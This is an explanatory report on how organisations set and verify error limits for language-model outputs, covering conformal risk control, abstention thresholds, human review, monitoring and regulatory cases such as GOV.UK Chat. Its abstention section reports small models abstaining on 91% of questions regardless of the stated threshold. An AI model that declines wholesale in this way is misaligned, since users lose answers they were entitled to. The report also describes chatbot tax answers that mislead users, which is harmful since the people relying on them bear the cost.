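The test also needs enough difficult cases. In *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support*, Yeh, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested four models on a related task, finding missing medicines in the records of 100 invented patients with kidney disease. They warn that overall accuracy can hide differences between models on borderline cases where guidelines are uncertain. For doses, that suggests adding test cases just above and below the safe maximum, and cases for patients whose maximum is lower, such as children or people with failing kidneys. The hospital should set a hard limit for missed overdoses that could kill, and have ordinary software check every dose against a fixed maximum, which doesn't need a language model.

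## Keeping errors within the limit: cutoffs, abstention and review

An insurer with a limit of 2 errors in 100 can score each letter's summary for how likely it is to be right and hold back those that score below a cutoff. The limit applies to the whole system, since any single summary is either right or wrong. The cutoff is a point on the scale of one particular score, and the insurer picks it so that the system stays within the limit.

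### What a cutoff does

The score might be the model's stated confidence, a model judge's grade, or how often repeated runs give the same answer. Suppose a model summarises 1,000 letters and gets 50 wrong.

| Cutoff | Summaries released | Wrong ones released | Error rate among released | Share withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 5.0% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 900 | 27 | 3.0% | 10% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 14 | 1.8% | 20% |
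| 0.9 | 600 | 6 | 1.0% | 40% |

A cutoff of 0.7 meets the 2% limit but leaves staff to deal with 200 letters, 164 of which the model had summarised correctly.

A better score would waste less of their time, up to a point. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, shows that any method must withhold at least

(e − α) / (1 − α)

of the outputs, where e is the error rate without a cutoff and α is the limit. For the insurer this is 0.03 / 0.98, or 31 letters, and it assumes a score that ranks every wrong summary below every right one. Real scores are much worse. Kotte tried six of them on open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Agreement between repeated runs was usually the best, and at its best it ranked a right answer above a wrong one in 82% of pairs. Several of the others barely beat chance on most tasks. On one set of factual questions the models got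 80% wrong, so a 10% limit would mean withholding at least 78% of the answers.

Some tools come with a ready-made cutoff. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists a hallucination score for which the vendor recommends 0.5, and the hallucination test in DeepEval, a software library, also defaults to 0.5. Neither cutoff is based on the insurer's limit. In the example, 0.5 leaves an error rate of 3%, but with a different score or different letters the same cutoff could leave 1% or 10%.

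### An early method for choosing a cutoff

In *How to Choose a Threshold for an Evaluation Metric* (2024), Sarmah, Li and colleagues at the asset manager BlackRock propose a general procedure for choosing a cutoff, adapted from how financial firms manage the risks of their models. The organisation first lists what could go wrong in the intended use and how much error its stakeholders will tolerate. It then collects answers that people have labelled as hallucinated or not, computes a cutoff from part of this data, and checks it on the rest. The paper concentrates on computing the cutoff and leaves the first step largely open.

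| Method | How it works |
|---|---|
| Z-score | Takes the mean score, plus or minus a multiple of its standard error |
| Densities | Estimates how common each score is among right and wrong answers, then applies Bayes' rule |
| Recall | Finds the score that a chosen share of the right answers reach |
| ROC curve | Finds the score that only a chosen share of the wrong answers reach |
| Conformal prediction | Labels each answer "pass", "fail" or both, so that the true label is included at a chosen rate |

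The trial used HaluBench, a public set of questions, source texts and labelled answers. Sarmah and colleagues dropped very short answers and those that some tools couldn't score, which left 7,703. Three software libraries, all running GPT-4o mini, gave each answer a faithfulness score, which is roughly the share of its claims that the source text supports. These are the results for UpTrain, the library whose scores best separated right answers from wrong ones.

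| Confidence level | Cutoff from recall | Cutoff from conformal prediction | Answers labelled both "pass" and "fail" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.75 | 0.54 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 63% |
| 95% | 0.33 | 0.45 | 63% |
| 97.5% | 0 | 0.45 | 63% |
| 99% | 0 | 0.26 | 68% |

The cutoffs fall as the confidence level rises, although a cautious organisation would want them to rise. Requiring 97.5% recall, meaning that 97.5% of right answers pass, lowered the cutoff to zero, where all the wrong answers pass too. The density method's cutoff was also zero at the highest confidence level. Conformal prediction met its target, including the true label 98% of the time at the 95% level. But it labelled 63% of answers both "pass" and "fail", which always includes the true label but doesn't show whether the answer is right.

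The z-score method failed completely. For each library it produced a range that began below 0 and ended above 1, on a scale that runs from 0 to 1. Sarmah and colleagues blame the way the scores bunch at the two ends. Their calculation also leaves out part of their own formula, which divides the standard deviation by the square root of the sample size. With that step included, the range for RAGAS, another of the libraries, is

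0.44 ± 1.96 × 0.40 / √7,703 = 0.431 to 0.449

This interval is no more useful as a cutoff. It describes the average score, and its calculation doesn't use the labels, so it can't show how many answers scoring above 0.449 are wrong.

More seriously, the procedure turns a tolerance of 5% hallucination into a confidence level of 95%, although the two are separate choices. The tolerance is the error rate the insurer will accept, and the confidence level is how sure it wants to be that the true rate is no higher. An insurer that tolerates 5% needs 59 letters without an error to be 95% confident of meeting that limit, and 90 to be 99% confident.

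The ROC method uses a different 5%, the share of wrong answers that pass the cutoff. Suppose 600 of 1,000 answers are right and 400 are wrong, and a cutoff lets through 300 right answers and 20 wrong ones. Then 5% of the wrong answers pass, but 6.3% of the released answers (20 of 320) are wrong.

### Conformal risk control

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, start from the tolerated error rate instead. Their method works for any loss that can only fall as the cutoff gets stricter. For the insurer, the loss is 1 if the system releases a wrong summary and 0 otherwise. Staff grade n letters, called the calibration set. For each possible cutoff they count k, the number of summaries that are both released and wrong, and they choose the lowest cutoff at which

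(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 in the numerator allows for the worst case, in which the system releases a wrong summary of the next letter.

Suppose that α is 10% and staff grade 19 letters. Four summaries are wrong, with scores of 0.93, 0.78, 0.55 and 0.31.

| Release summaries that score above | Released and wrong (k) | (k + 1) / 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 25% |
| 0.31 | 3 | 20% |
| 0.55 | 2 | 15% |
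| 0.78 | 1 | 10% |
| 0.93 | 0 | 5% |

The insurer would release summaries that score above 0.78. For a limit of 2%, it would need at least 49 graded letters, even if its cutoff held back every wrong summary of those letters.

The guarantee is that the probability of the system releasing a wrong summary of the next letter is at most 10%. It assumes that the 20 letters are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. As *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains, the probability is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new cases. The 10% limit may therefore not hold for a particular set of 19 letters. If the model's error rate without a cutoff is well above 15%, about one set in five will lead to a cutoff that releases wrong summaries of more than 15% of letters.

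The 10% is also a share of all letters, including those withheld. If 9 of the 19 summaries score above 0.78, the system releases about 47% of letters, and up to 21% of the released summaries could be wrong without breaking the guarantee. The method can't simply limit the error rate among released summaries instead, because that rate doesn't always fall as the cutoff rises; it goes up when a correct summary is withheld. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends the method to losses that sometimes rise with the cutoff, if the calibration set is large enough.

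Kotte directly controls the error rate among released outputs at a stated confidence level. It starts from the strictest cutoff and loosens it until the observed error rate among released outputs, plus a safety margin, exceeds the limit. With the simplest margin and 90% confidence, the insurer would need 3,745 released summaries without an error to certify a limit of 2%. With an exact calculation for right-or-wrong outcomes, it would need only 114.

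At error limits of up to 20%, Kotte's best formula certified only 80 of 716 combinations of model, task, score and limit. None of the 80 exceeded its limit on held-out data in the main run. Most of the others had no realistic chance of being certified, because the models made too many errors to begin with.

*IntroConformal* (2026) applied risk control to models that answer questions about images. The measured error rate stayed below the guaranteed 17%, but here too, stricter limits meant withholding more answers. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) studied models that turn questions into database queries and found that the reported risk depends on how researchers decide whether a query is correct. If they label queries wrongly, the guarantee is of little use to anyone who relies on the answers.

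### When the inputs change

Suppose the insurer's system releases wrong summaries of 1% of typed letters and 8% of handwritten ones. If 10% of letters are handwritten, the overall rate is 1.7%, within the limit. If a power cut leads many customers to write by hand and their share rises to 40%, the overall rate becomes 3.8%. The model and the cutoff are the same, but incoming letters are no longer exchangeable with the calibration set.

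Kotte set cutoffs on one dataset and used them on another. The error rate among released outputs exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 such transfers. Adjusting the cutoff after each result did no better, because the models got at least 40% of the new cases wrong and only withholding nearly all outputs could have met the limit.

As a partial remedy, Angelopoulos and colleagues propose giving more weight to calibration letters of kinds that have become more common. If the share of handwritten letters doubled, the insurer could double their weight. This works only if the system remains as accurate on each kind of letter as before.

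### When a model should decline to answer

Instead of using a cutoff from a calibration set, an organisation can work one out from the cost of errors, if the score is a trustworthy probability. The break-even calculation for a whole system also works for a single answer. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs c points and declining earns nothing, answering pays when the probability of being right, p, satisfies

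p > c / (1 + c)

| Cost of a wrong answer (c) | Answer only if p is above |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |
| 99 | 99% |

If declining carries a penalty of d points, perhaps because a customer has to wait for a person, the threshold falls to (c − d) / (1 + c). When c is 9 and d is 1, the threshold is 80% instead of 90%.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating this rule, including the threshold and the penalty, in benchmark prompts. (It gives the penalty for a threshold of 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3.) The rule helps only if the model can estimate its chance of being right and acts on the estimate.

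The evidence so far is discouraging. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the stated threshold from 50% to 90% should have increased abstention, but the rate fell by less than one percentage point. The models barely responded to the threshold even when the prompt gave the probability that their answer was right. The 91% abstention rate alone could have been mistaken for compliance with the threshold.

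Larger models do somewhat better. Moon reports that in a 2026 test by Kalai and colleagues, four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at thresholds of 75% and 90% they still scored worse than if they had never answered. The prompt's wording also affects how often models abstain. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 3 27B hardly ever abstained at thresholds below 80% with a prompt written for GPT-4o, and the researchers had to try 20 rewordings to find ones that worked.

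Ordinary software can apply the threshold instead. The model gives an answer and a confidence, and the software withholds the answer if the confidence is too low. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that this could improve scores on a difficult exam more than letting models decide for themselves. But the confidence has to be well calibrated. When Moon adjusted the confidence scores on one set of trivia questions and used them on another, the external threshold did worse at 75% than simply telling the model to answer or abstain.

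### How many errors reviewers catch

Outputs below the cutoff usually go to a person, and some organisations have a person check every output. If 10% of outputs are wrong and reviewers catch 70% of the errors, 3% of outputs are still wrong.

The 70% catch rate is often a guess. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, 13 to 15 of the physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* gives an average miss rate of two thirds. That rate would leave 6.7% of outputs wrong instead of 3%, though four errors are too few to give a general figure.

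In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked a model's ratings of teaching videos. They caught 44% of planted errors and objected to 10% of correct ratings. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest. They rarely changed their own ratings afterwards, so noticing an error did not always lead to a correction.

A wrong suggestion can make a reviewer less accurate than working alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers rated 46% of mammograms correctly, down from 82%, and inexperienced readers rated 20% correctly, down from 80%. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. Because this design built up trust before testing it, the results may not carry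 over to a real clinic.

Review can work much better than this. *For the record* cites evidence that review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. It adds that omissions may be especially hard to spot, because the reviewer must notice something that isn't there. AI reviewers have the same weakness. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system caught 71 and all the systems together caught 93. The seven they all missed were omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) got better results on clinical notes by first listing the facts in the conversation and then looking for each one in the note. Even so, its best method caught only a little over a third of the notes with an omission.

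The share of errors caught also depends on how much the reviewer checks. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) had Claude Sonnet 5.5 check financial briefs against company statements, one line at a time. The model caught 32% of defective briefs with one look-up, 48% with three and 100% with nine. The paper counted each look-up as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours, so a full check takes 27 minutes and saves time overall only if more than 27 / 600 = 4.5% of briefs are defective. As models improve, full review of every output becomes harder to justify, and a cutoff that picks out doubtful outputs for review becomes more valuable.

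The insurer has to count the errors that staff miss in review as well as those the system releases on its own. With the cutoff of 0.7, the system releases 14 wrong summaries and sends another 36 to staff. If staff catch 70% of those, they miss about 11. The total is 25 in 1,000, or 2.5%, which exceeds the 2% limit, although the automatic releases alone meet it. The insurer can measure staff's catch rate by planting known errors in drafts and, before the drafts go out, removing any that staff miss.

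### Monitoring after release

Live monitoring means grading a random sample of real outputs at regular intervals. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a two-month pilot in which physicians graded 356 of 7,545 AI-drafted notes, recording the type of each error and how much harm it could do if uncorrected. Relying on users to report errors is riskier. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of British general practitioners, 16% of those using ambient AI tools said they corrected a tenth or less of the documentation.

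Suppose that the insurer grades 300 released summaries a month and investigates if it finds 8 or more errors.

| True error rate | Chance of 8 or more errors in 300 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 1% |
| 2% | 25% |
| 3% | 68% |
| 5% | 98% |

A system with a 1% error rate would rarely set off a false alarm, and a jump to 5% would almost certainly show up within a month. A rise to 3% could go unnoticed for a month or two, though a larger sample would reveal it sooner.

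The insurer should also grade some of the withheld summaries. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) describes a way to adjust abstention as feedback arrives, with a guarantee that tightens as cases accumulate. But Kotte proves that if inputs may change in any way and an organisation finds out only whether its released outputs were correct, no method that releases anything can guarantee staying within the limit at every moment. A monitor that also received feedback on withheld outputs stayed within the limit in all 16 of Kotte's transfers, by withholding whatever it couldn't certify.

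The insurer could agree on its responses in advance:

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A severe error | Stop automatic release for that kind of letter and find the cause |
| 8 or more errors in the monthly sample | Send every summary to staff until the system passes a new test |
| A sudden change in the share withheld | Check whether the letters or the scores have changed |
| A new kind of letter | Send it to staff until there are enough graded examples |
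| A new model, prompt or scoring method | Set a new cutoff and repeat the full test before release |

The last trigger applies even when the new model is better. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) lists a fixed model among the assumptions behind the guarantee. Suppose a new version gets 3% of letters wrong instead of 5%, but gives every summary a confidence score above 0.9. The old cutoff of 0.7 would then withhold nothing, and the error rate among released summaries would rise from 1.8% to 3%.

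## How regulators and organisations set the limit

The insurer set its own limit of 2 errors in 100. NIST's guidance on AI risk, the European Union's AI Act and US guidance on the models that banks use all describe a process but give no figure. They leave the limit for others to set, though not always for the organisation that uses the system.

### NIST on risk tolerance

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), part of the agency's AI Risk Management Framework, treats risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how serious its consequences would be. Risk tolerance is how much risk an organisation is ready to bear to achieve its objectives. The framework is voluntary and does not prescribe a tolerance. Under the framework, an organisation should follow any limit already set by a law, an industry or a profession, and define a reasonable one if none exists.

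NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is more specific about the process. It lists outcomes an organisation should achieve, five of which relate directly to an error limit. The last column of the table applies these five to the insurer.

| Outcome | What the organisation does | For the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Map 1.5 | Decides and documents its risk tolerances | Writes down 2% for misstated claims and 0.1% for severe errors |
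| Map 3.2 | Examines what errors could cost, including costs other than money | Counts the distress of a customer whose valid claim it refuses |
| Measure 2.3 | Measures performance in conditions like those of actual use | Tests on its own letters |
| Measure 2.6 | Shows that the remaining risk is within the tolerance | Checks that the test supports an error rate below the limit |
| Govern 2.3 | Has its executives take responsibility for decisions about risk | Has a senior manager approve the limit and the release |

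An insurer could do all of this with a limit of 20%. The only obstacle is the word "reasonable", which NIST does not define. Even the advice to consult affected communities applies "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance", so an organisation with a high tolerance for risk could decide that it needs to consult fewer people. NIST does say that if severe harm is happening, or serious harm is imminent, the organisation should stop using the system until it can manage the risk.

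There are good reasons not to set a fixed limit on errors. An error rate that is acceptable in first drafts of letters would be dangerous in drug doses, and NIST expects tolerances to change as systems and social norms do. It also warns that trying to eliminate every failure can waste resources needed for the worst ones. Human performance could serve as a baseline instead, and NIST says that systems meant to replace or assist people need such a baseline, but that it is hard to establish because AI systems do tasks differently from people.

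NIST points out that the developer of a system may measure risk differently from the organisation that buys and uses it. A supplier might count a summary of a car accident claim as correct if every sentence in it is true, while an insurer counts the same summary as wrong if it leaves out the second driver. A 1% error limit set by the supplier and a 2% limit set by the insurer would then not be comparable, because they count different errors.

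### A test built for one use

In August 2026 NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2), which describes how to build a test for a particular use. TEVV stands for "test, evaluation, verification, and validation", and "athlon" comes from sports such as the decathlon. An organisation assembles its own set of events and tools to produce data on what it needs to know. Comments on the draft closed on 6 October.

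The risk consultant Larry Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, describes the four stages and notes that the draft has no standard list of tests that every system must pass. For the insurer, the stages might go like this:

1. Articulate and organise. The insurer wants to know whether it can send summaries to claims handlers without a check.
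2. Define and construct. It defines a misstated claim, draws 1,000 letters and plans a trial in which handlers use the summaries.
3. Apply and measure. It runs the test and the trial, and records the errors of each kind.
4. Synthesise and interrogate. It works out what the results support. They might justify automatic release for typed letters but not for handwritten ones.

The draft also discusses Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can become less reliable once it is a target. Suppose the insurer promises its staff a bonus if the measured error rate falls below 2%. Staff could earn it by interpreting "misstated" more narrowly, which would lower the measured rate without improving the summaries. Partly for this reason, NIST recommends several complementary kinds of test, including tests in real use. Marks suggests that managers ask what an evaluation proved and what it left untested,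 instead of whether the system passed.

That advice is sensible for interpreting results, but it doesn't replace a limit set before the test. Without one, a manager who wants to launch could see a score of 3% at the fourth stage and decide it is good enough.

### Binding rules in Europe and guidance for US banks

The EU's AI Act imposes legal duties on accuracy for systems it classes as high-risk, including many that screen job applicants, assess people's creditworthiness or decide who is eligible for public benefits. Article 9 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to reduce the risks until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds it defined beforehand. Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the provider must declare in the instructions for use, but neither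 article gives a figure for acceptable risk or accuracy.

So under the Act, the provider sets the threshold first. An employer who buys a screening tool can read its declared accuracy, but the provider may have measured it on applicants for very different jobs. The employer can set a stricter limit and test the tool on its own applications. The arguments for testing on one's own letters also apply here.

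Most of these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. In May the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The main guidance on model risk for US banks was SR 11-7, a letter the Federal Reserve issued in 2011, until the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators replaced it in April 2026. SR 11-7 told banks to have people independent of a model's developers test and challenge the model, and to keep monitoring it in use, but set no maximum error rate. The revised guidance also describes a process without setting a maximum error rate, and it excludes generative AI. A bank that wants a language model to summarise loan files therefore has to use its general risk management to choose both the limit and the test.

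### GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat shows how an organisation can test a system at length without publishing a limit. It answers the public's questions about tax, benefits, driving and other dealings with the UK government. The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first prototype in 2023. Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that the chatbot initially ran on the same technology as ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's Claude.

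The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) explains how the chat system works. A model first classifies each message, for example as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that government guidance can answer. For a question, the software searches GOV.UK for passages with a similar meaning, gives them to the model and instructs it to base its answer only on them. One safety check can block the question before the model answers, and another examines the answer before the user sees it.

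GDS judged the system by six criteria.

| Criterion | What it asks |
|---|---|
| Groundedness | Does the answer keep to the GOV.UK passages? |
| Relevance and answer rate | Does it address the question, and does the system handle questions outside its scope properly? |
| Factual accuracy | Do the facts match GOV.UK? |
| Factual completeness | Are all the necessary details there? |
| Reliability | Are performance and answers consistent? |
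| Reputational safety | Has GDS reduced the risk of inappropriate or inaccurate content? |

Model judges scored successive versions, partly by comparing answers with ideal ones. Specialists from GDS and other departments also graded answers, and automatic monitoring flagged problems in live use for people to review. GDS wanted every change to improve at least one criterion without worsening any other. This is a good rule for comparing two versions because it stops a gain in speed or tone from hiding a loss in accuracy. But it doesn't set a minimum standard, so a change that raised accuracy from 50% to 52% without worsening any other criterion would satisfy it.

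### What the pilots measured

The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026) describes two public pilots. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on a website. In the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the GOV.UK app over four weeks. Accuracy rose from 76% in the earliest benchmark to 90%. The system answered 88% of the questions within its scope and took 10.7 seconds per answer on average.

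The accuracy and the answer rate need to be read together. If the 90% applies to the answers given, 100 questions within the system's scope would lead to these results:

| Result | Questions |
|---|---|
| An accurate answer | 79 |
| An inaccurate answer | 9 |
| No answer | 12 |

GDS has tried to avoid the usual trade-off between errors and unanswered questions by having the system ask users to clarify ambiguous questions. Users were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster answers, but GDS considers accuracy more important than speed. One of its managers said the team chose a model to get the highest accuracy with an acceptable delay. So the team had some kind of limit on delay, but only a goal for accuracy.

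For the second pilot, GDS reviewed answers to 1,338 questions. If the 90% comes from that review, its margin of sampling error is about 1.6 percentage points, or slightly more because questions from the same user may be alike. The larger uncertainty is what the remaining 10% of answers contain.

GDS counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published GOV.UK content. The answers that failed often dealt with only part of a question, so an error rate of 10% does not mean that one answer in ten was false. The error rate also includes both minor and serious omissions. An answer that explains how to renew a passport but omits the helpline's opening hours is still useful, while one that explains a benefit but omits the income limit could cost someone money.

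The definition is also poorly suited to the system GDS designed. When GOV.UK has no complete answer, the model is supposed to give a partial one and acknowledge the gap, which GDS rightly prefers to misleading the user. If graders fail an answer for being partial, the measured error rate will include cases in which the system worked as intended. Separate figures for harmless gaps, misleading gaps and false statements would have been more informative than a single figure.

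GDS's accounts of the pilots give no such breakdown and no pass mark. GDS said that the findings made it confident enough to open the service more widely, that accuracy was in line with industry benchmarks, and that the system did better on questions about government than widely used consumer assistants. *GOV.UK Chat*, the transparency record that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in October 2025, also states no minimum accuracy. It lists inaccurate answers as a risk and reports that the current version beat "industry standards", without identifying them. Doing better than other assistants is evidence of good engineering, but all of them, including GOV.UK Chat, might be too inaccurate for questions about tax.

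In the safety tests, users made 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into giving an inappropriate or harmful answer, and GDS says its safeguards stopped all of them. If those attempts were a random sample, the success rate would be below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. But attackers learn from failed attempts and share methods that work, so later attempts may be harder to stop. DSIT accepts in its record that nobody can guarantee every attempt will fail.

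### After the launch

The Government Digital Service (GDS) released the chatbot in the app without publicity on 26 March 2026 and launched it officially on 14 May. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked it over 15,000 questions. GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that it performed as well as it had in the recent pilot. If it answered 13,000 of those questions with 90% accuracy, about 1,300 answers fell short of the standard.

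Almost at once, Dan Neidle, a tax expert and former lawyer, told The Times that some of the chatbot's answers on tax were misleading and gave the impression of advice. Think Digital Partners' *GOV.UK gets conversational as government launches AI chatbot* (2026) mentions answers about capital gains tax and the income threshold for tax-free childcare, a government scheme that helps working parents pay for care.

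*The model is not the service* (2026), by the consultancy Bearing & Course Advisory, gives more detail of the childcare example. Someone asked how a rise in income from £99,000 to £100,000 would affect their eligibility. The chatbot reportedly answered that they would stay eligible because the scheme had no upper limit that affected them at that level. Parents lose eligibility if they expect an adjusted net income of more than £100,000, so a person with exactly £100,000 is still eligible and the chatbot's conclusion could have been right. But if the £99,000 was a salary and the person also had £500 of taxable interest, the rise would have taken them over the limit, and the answer gave them no reason to check.

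DSIT disputed the criticism and said the chatbot had responded appropriately to Neidle's questions, according to National Technology News' *UK government launches Claude-powered AI chatbot*. If the childcare answer was as reported, that is hard to reconcile with GDS's own definition of accuracy, because an answer that omits the threshold, the most important detail, is incomplete. However, the published accounts give only parts of the exchanges, and the full answers may have included warnings or links.

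An independent test in May found similar problems. For *The new GOV.UK chatbot* (2026), the Low Incomes Tax Reform Group (LITRG) asked the chatbot a series of common tax questions. It dealt well with one about whether £5,000 of bank interest requires a tax return. But when the chatbot was asked about giving a house to a sister, it answered that no capital gains tax would be due. Tax law generally treats such a gift as a sale at market value, so the giver could face a large tax bill.

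A third answer is harder to grade. A user with a pension of £33,000 asked whether they had to give back their winter fuel payment, and the chatbot began with a confident "No". People have to repay it if their total taxable income is above £35,000, so the answer is wrong for someone with another £3,000 of taxable income from savings. Further down, the chatbot suggested checking total income and linked to the right page. A grader who reads the whole answer might pass it, even though that person would be misled if they stopped after the first line. Grading what users understood would catch this, but it would cost more than grading the text.

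LITRG thought that accuracy on tax was below 90% but acknowledged that its sample was much smaller than GDS's. A few errors in a small sample would prove little. For example, a system that was right 90% of the time would get four or more questions wrong in about 13% of 20-question tests. Both findings could be correct if accuracy varied by subject. If a third of all questions were about tax, with an accuracy of 80%, and the rest had an accuracy of 95%, the average would be 90%. Tax was among the subjects that people asked about most, so GDS could settle whether both are correct by publishing accuracy for each subject.

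### The comparison with people

According to Bearing & Course Advisory, Ian Murray, then the minister for digital government, told The Times before the launch that the chatbot was "much more accurate than the human context". GDS's accounts of the pilots include no accuracy figure for helpline staff, and DSIT wrote in its transparency record that "there is no comparable legacy process". The minister's claim can't serve as a standard without a test in which staff answer the same questions as the chatbot and the same graders mark both sets of answers.

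Such a test would also have to let the staff work normally. Bearing & Course Advisory points out that an adviser can ask about a caller's other income, look up their records or pass them to a specialist. A chatbot that beats an adviser on written questions might still be part of a worse service if it has to answer without knowing the person's circumstances. GDS found that some users wanted this kind of help and is working on a way to hand them over to departmental staff.

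People who use the chatbot instead of a helpline also have to check its answers. The transparency record form asks about human review, and DSIT's entry says that users can see which pages an answer came from and are encouraged to check them. The review is therefore left to users, who asked because they didn't know the answer. But the government's press release, *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support*, promised business owners "instant, reliable answers", which gives them little reason to check. LITRG reminds users that they remain responsible for following the tax rules, and that checking can help them avoid penalties.

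As in the benefits agency example, a limit based only on the government's own costs would be too high, because users bear the consequences of many errors. GDS could set separate limits, such as 10% for answers with any gap and 0.1% for answers that would lead someone to lose an entitlement or miss a tax bill. Checking the 0.1% limit would need a much larger test than the second pilot's. Even if reviewers had found none of these more serious errors among the pilot's 1,338 answers, the true rate could have been as high as 0.22%.

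### Prescriptions in Utah

Utah has published a schedule of oversight rather than an accuracy score. On 5 October 2026, nine months after the Doctronic pilot began, the state started another pilot, in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the system can choose only from a short list of topical treatments, and that physicians check less as the number of patients grows.

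The last column shows how high the true error rate could still be, with 95% confidence, if physicians had found no errors by the end of each stage.

| Patients | What a physician does | Highest plausible error rate |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription beforehand | 3.0% |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews every decision afterwards | 0.6% |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

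Finding no errors in the first 100 patients is weak evidence, because a system that made an error with 1 patient in 100 would still have a 37% chance of completing that stage without an error. Its chance of completing all 500 without one would be less than 1%, so the second stage is far more informative. By then, though, the patients already have their prescriptions, so the review can correct mistakes but not prevent them.

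The calculation also assumes that physicians notice every error. If they missed half, a true error rate of up to 1.2% would be compatible with recording no errors in 500 cases. Physicians who approve prescriptions one after another may come to trust the system, as the radiologists in Dratsch's experiment trusted the suggestions they were given. Having a second physician choose a treatment for some patients without seeing the system's choice would give a better estimate of how many errors the reviews miss.

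A trial of 500 patients is also too small to reveal much about rare, serious harm. A mistake that happens once in 5,000 prescriptions would not appear in 90% of such trials. The short list of treatments probably protects patients more here than the reviews do, because it limits how much damage any mistake can cause. A pilot that let the system choose any drug would need far more cases before anyone relaxed the checks.

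After the 500th patient, detecting errors depends on the weekly sample. If it contained 20 prescriptions, a system with an error rate of 2% would show no errors in about two weeks out of three. Over ten weeks, the chance of seeing none would fall to under 2%. The physicians should therefore add up their results over time instead of judging each week separately.

The figures of 100 and 500 set how many patients the system treats before oversight loosens, not how many errors it may make. A complete rule would also cover what happens if it makes errors. Three errors among the first 100 patients, for example, would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 7.6%. The state could then stop the pilot, extend the first stage or continue as planned, and patients would have good reason to want that decision made before any errors occur.

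### Summaries at a financial regulator

Australia's financial regulator, ASIC, has published a comparison between a model and people, which GOV.UK Chat lacks. In early 2024 it tested whether a model could summarise submissions to a parliamentary inquiry. ASIC staff summarised the same documents, and assessors marked both sets without knowing that a model had written some of them. The staff's summaries received 81% of the available marks and the model's received 47%.

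The trial used Llama 2 70B, which is far behind current models, and only five documents, so its result is weak evidence of what a model could do now. Its method is still useful. Because staff did the same task under the same marking scheme, ASIC could see that people also fell well short of full marks. An organisation that required 90% from a model on that scheme would have been asking for more than its own staff achieved. ASIC didn't use the summaries in its regulatory work, so it could also test the model without exposing anyone to its mistakes.

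### Who chooses and who pays

| | GOV.UK Chat | Acne prescriptions in Utah | ASIC's trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decided how to proceed | GDS, part of the government department that offers the service | The state, which approved the company's pilot | ASIC |
| Main public evidence | 90% accuracy and an 88% answer rate | A schedule of reviews by physicians | Marks of 81% for staff and 47% for the model |
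| What the published numbers limit | Nothing; they describe performance | How many patients the system treats before checks are relaxed | Nothing; they compare the model with people |
| Who bears an error | The user, who may lose money or face a penalty | The patient | Nobody outside the trial |

An advantage of Utah's arrangement is that a public body, rather than the company, approved the conditions. GDS developed, tested and operated its system itself. It tested extensively and worked with the government's AI Security Institute on safety, but GDS or its department seems to have decided that 90% was enough. That isn't improper, and NIST expects organisations to make such decisions under its framework. But it makes a published limit more valuable, because outsiders could use the limit to check whether the evidence justified the release.

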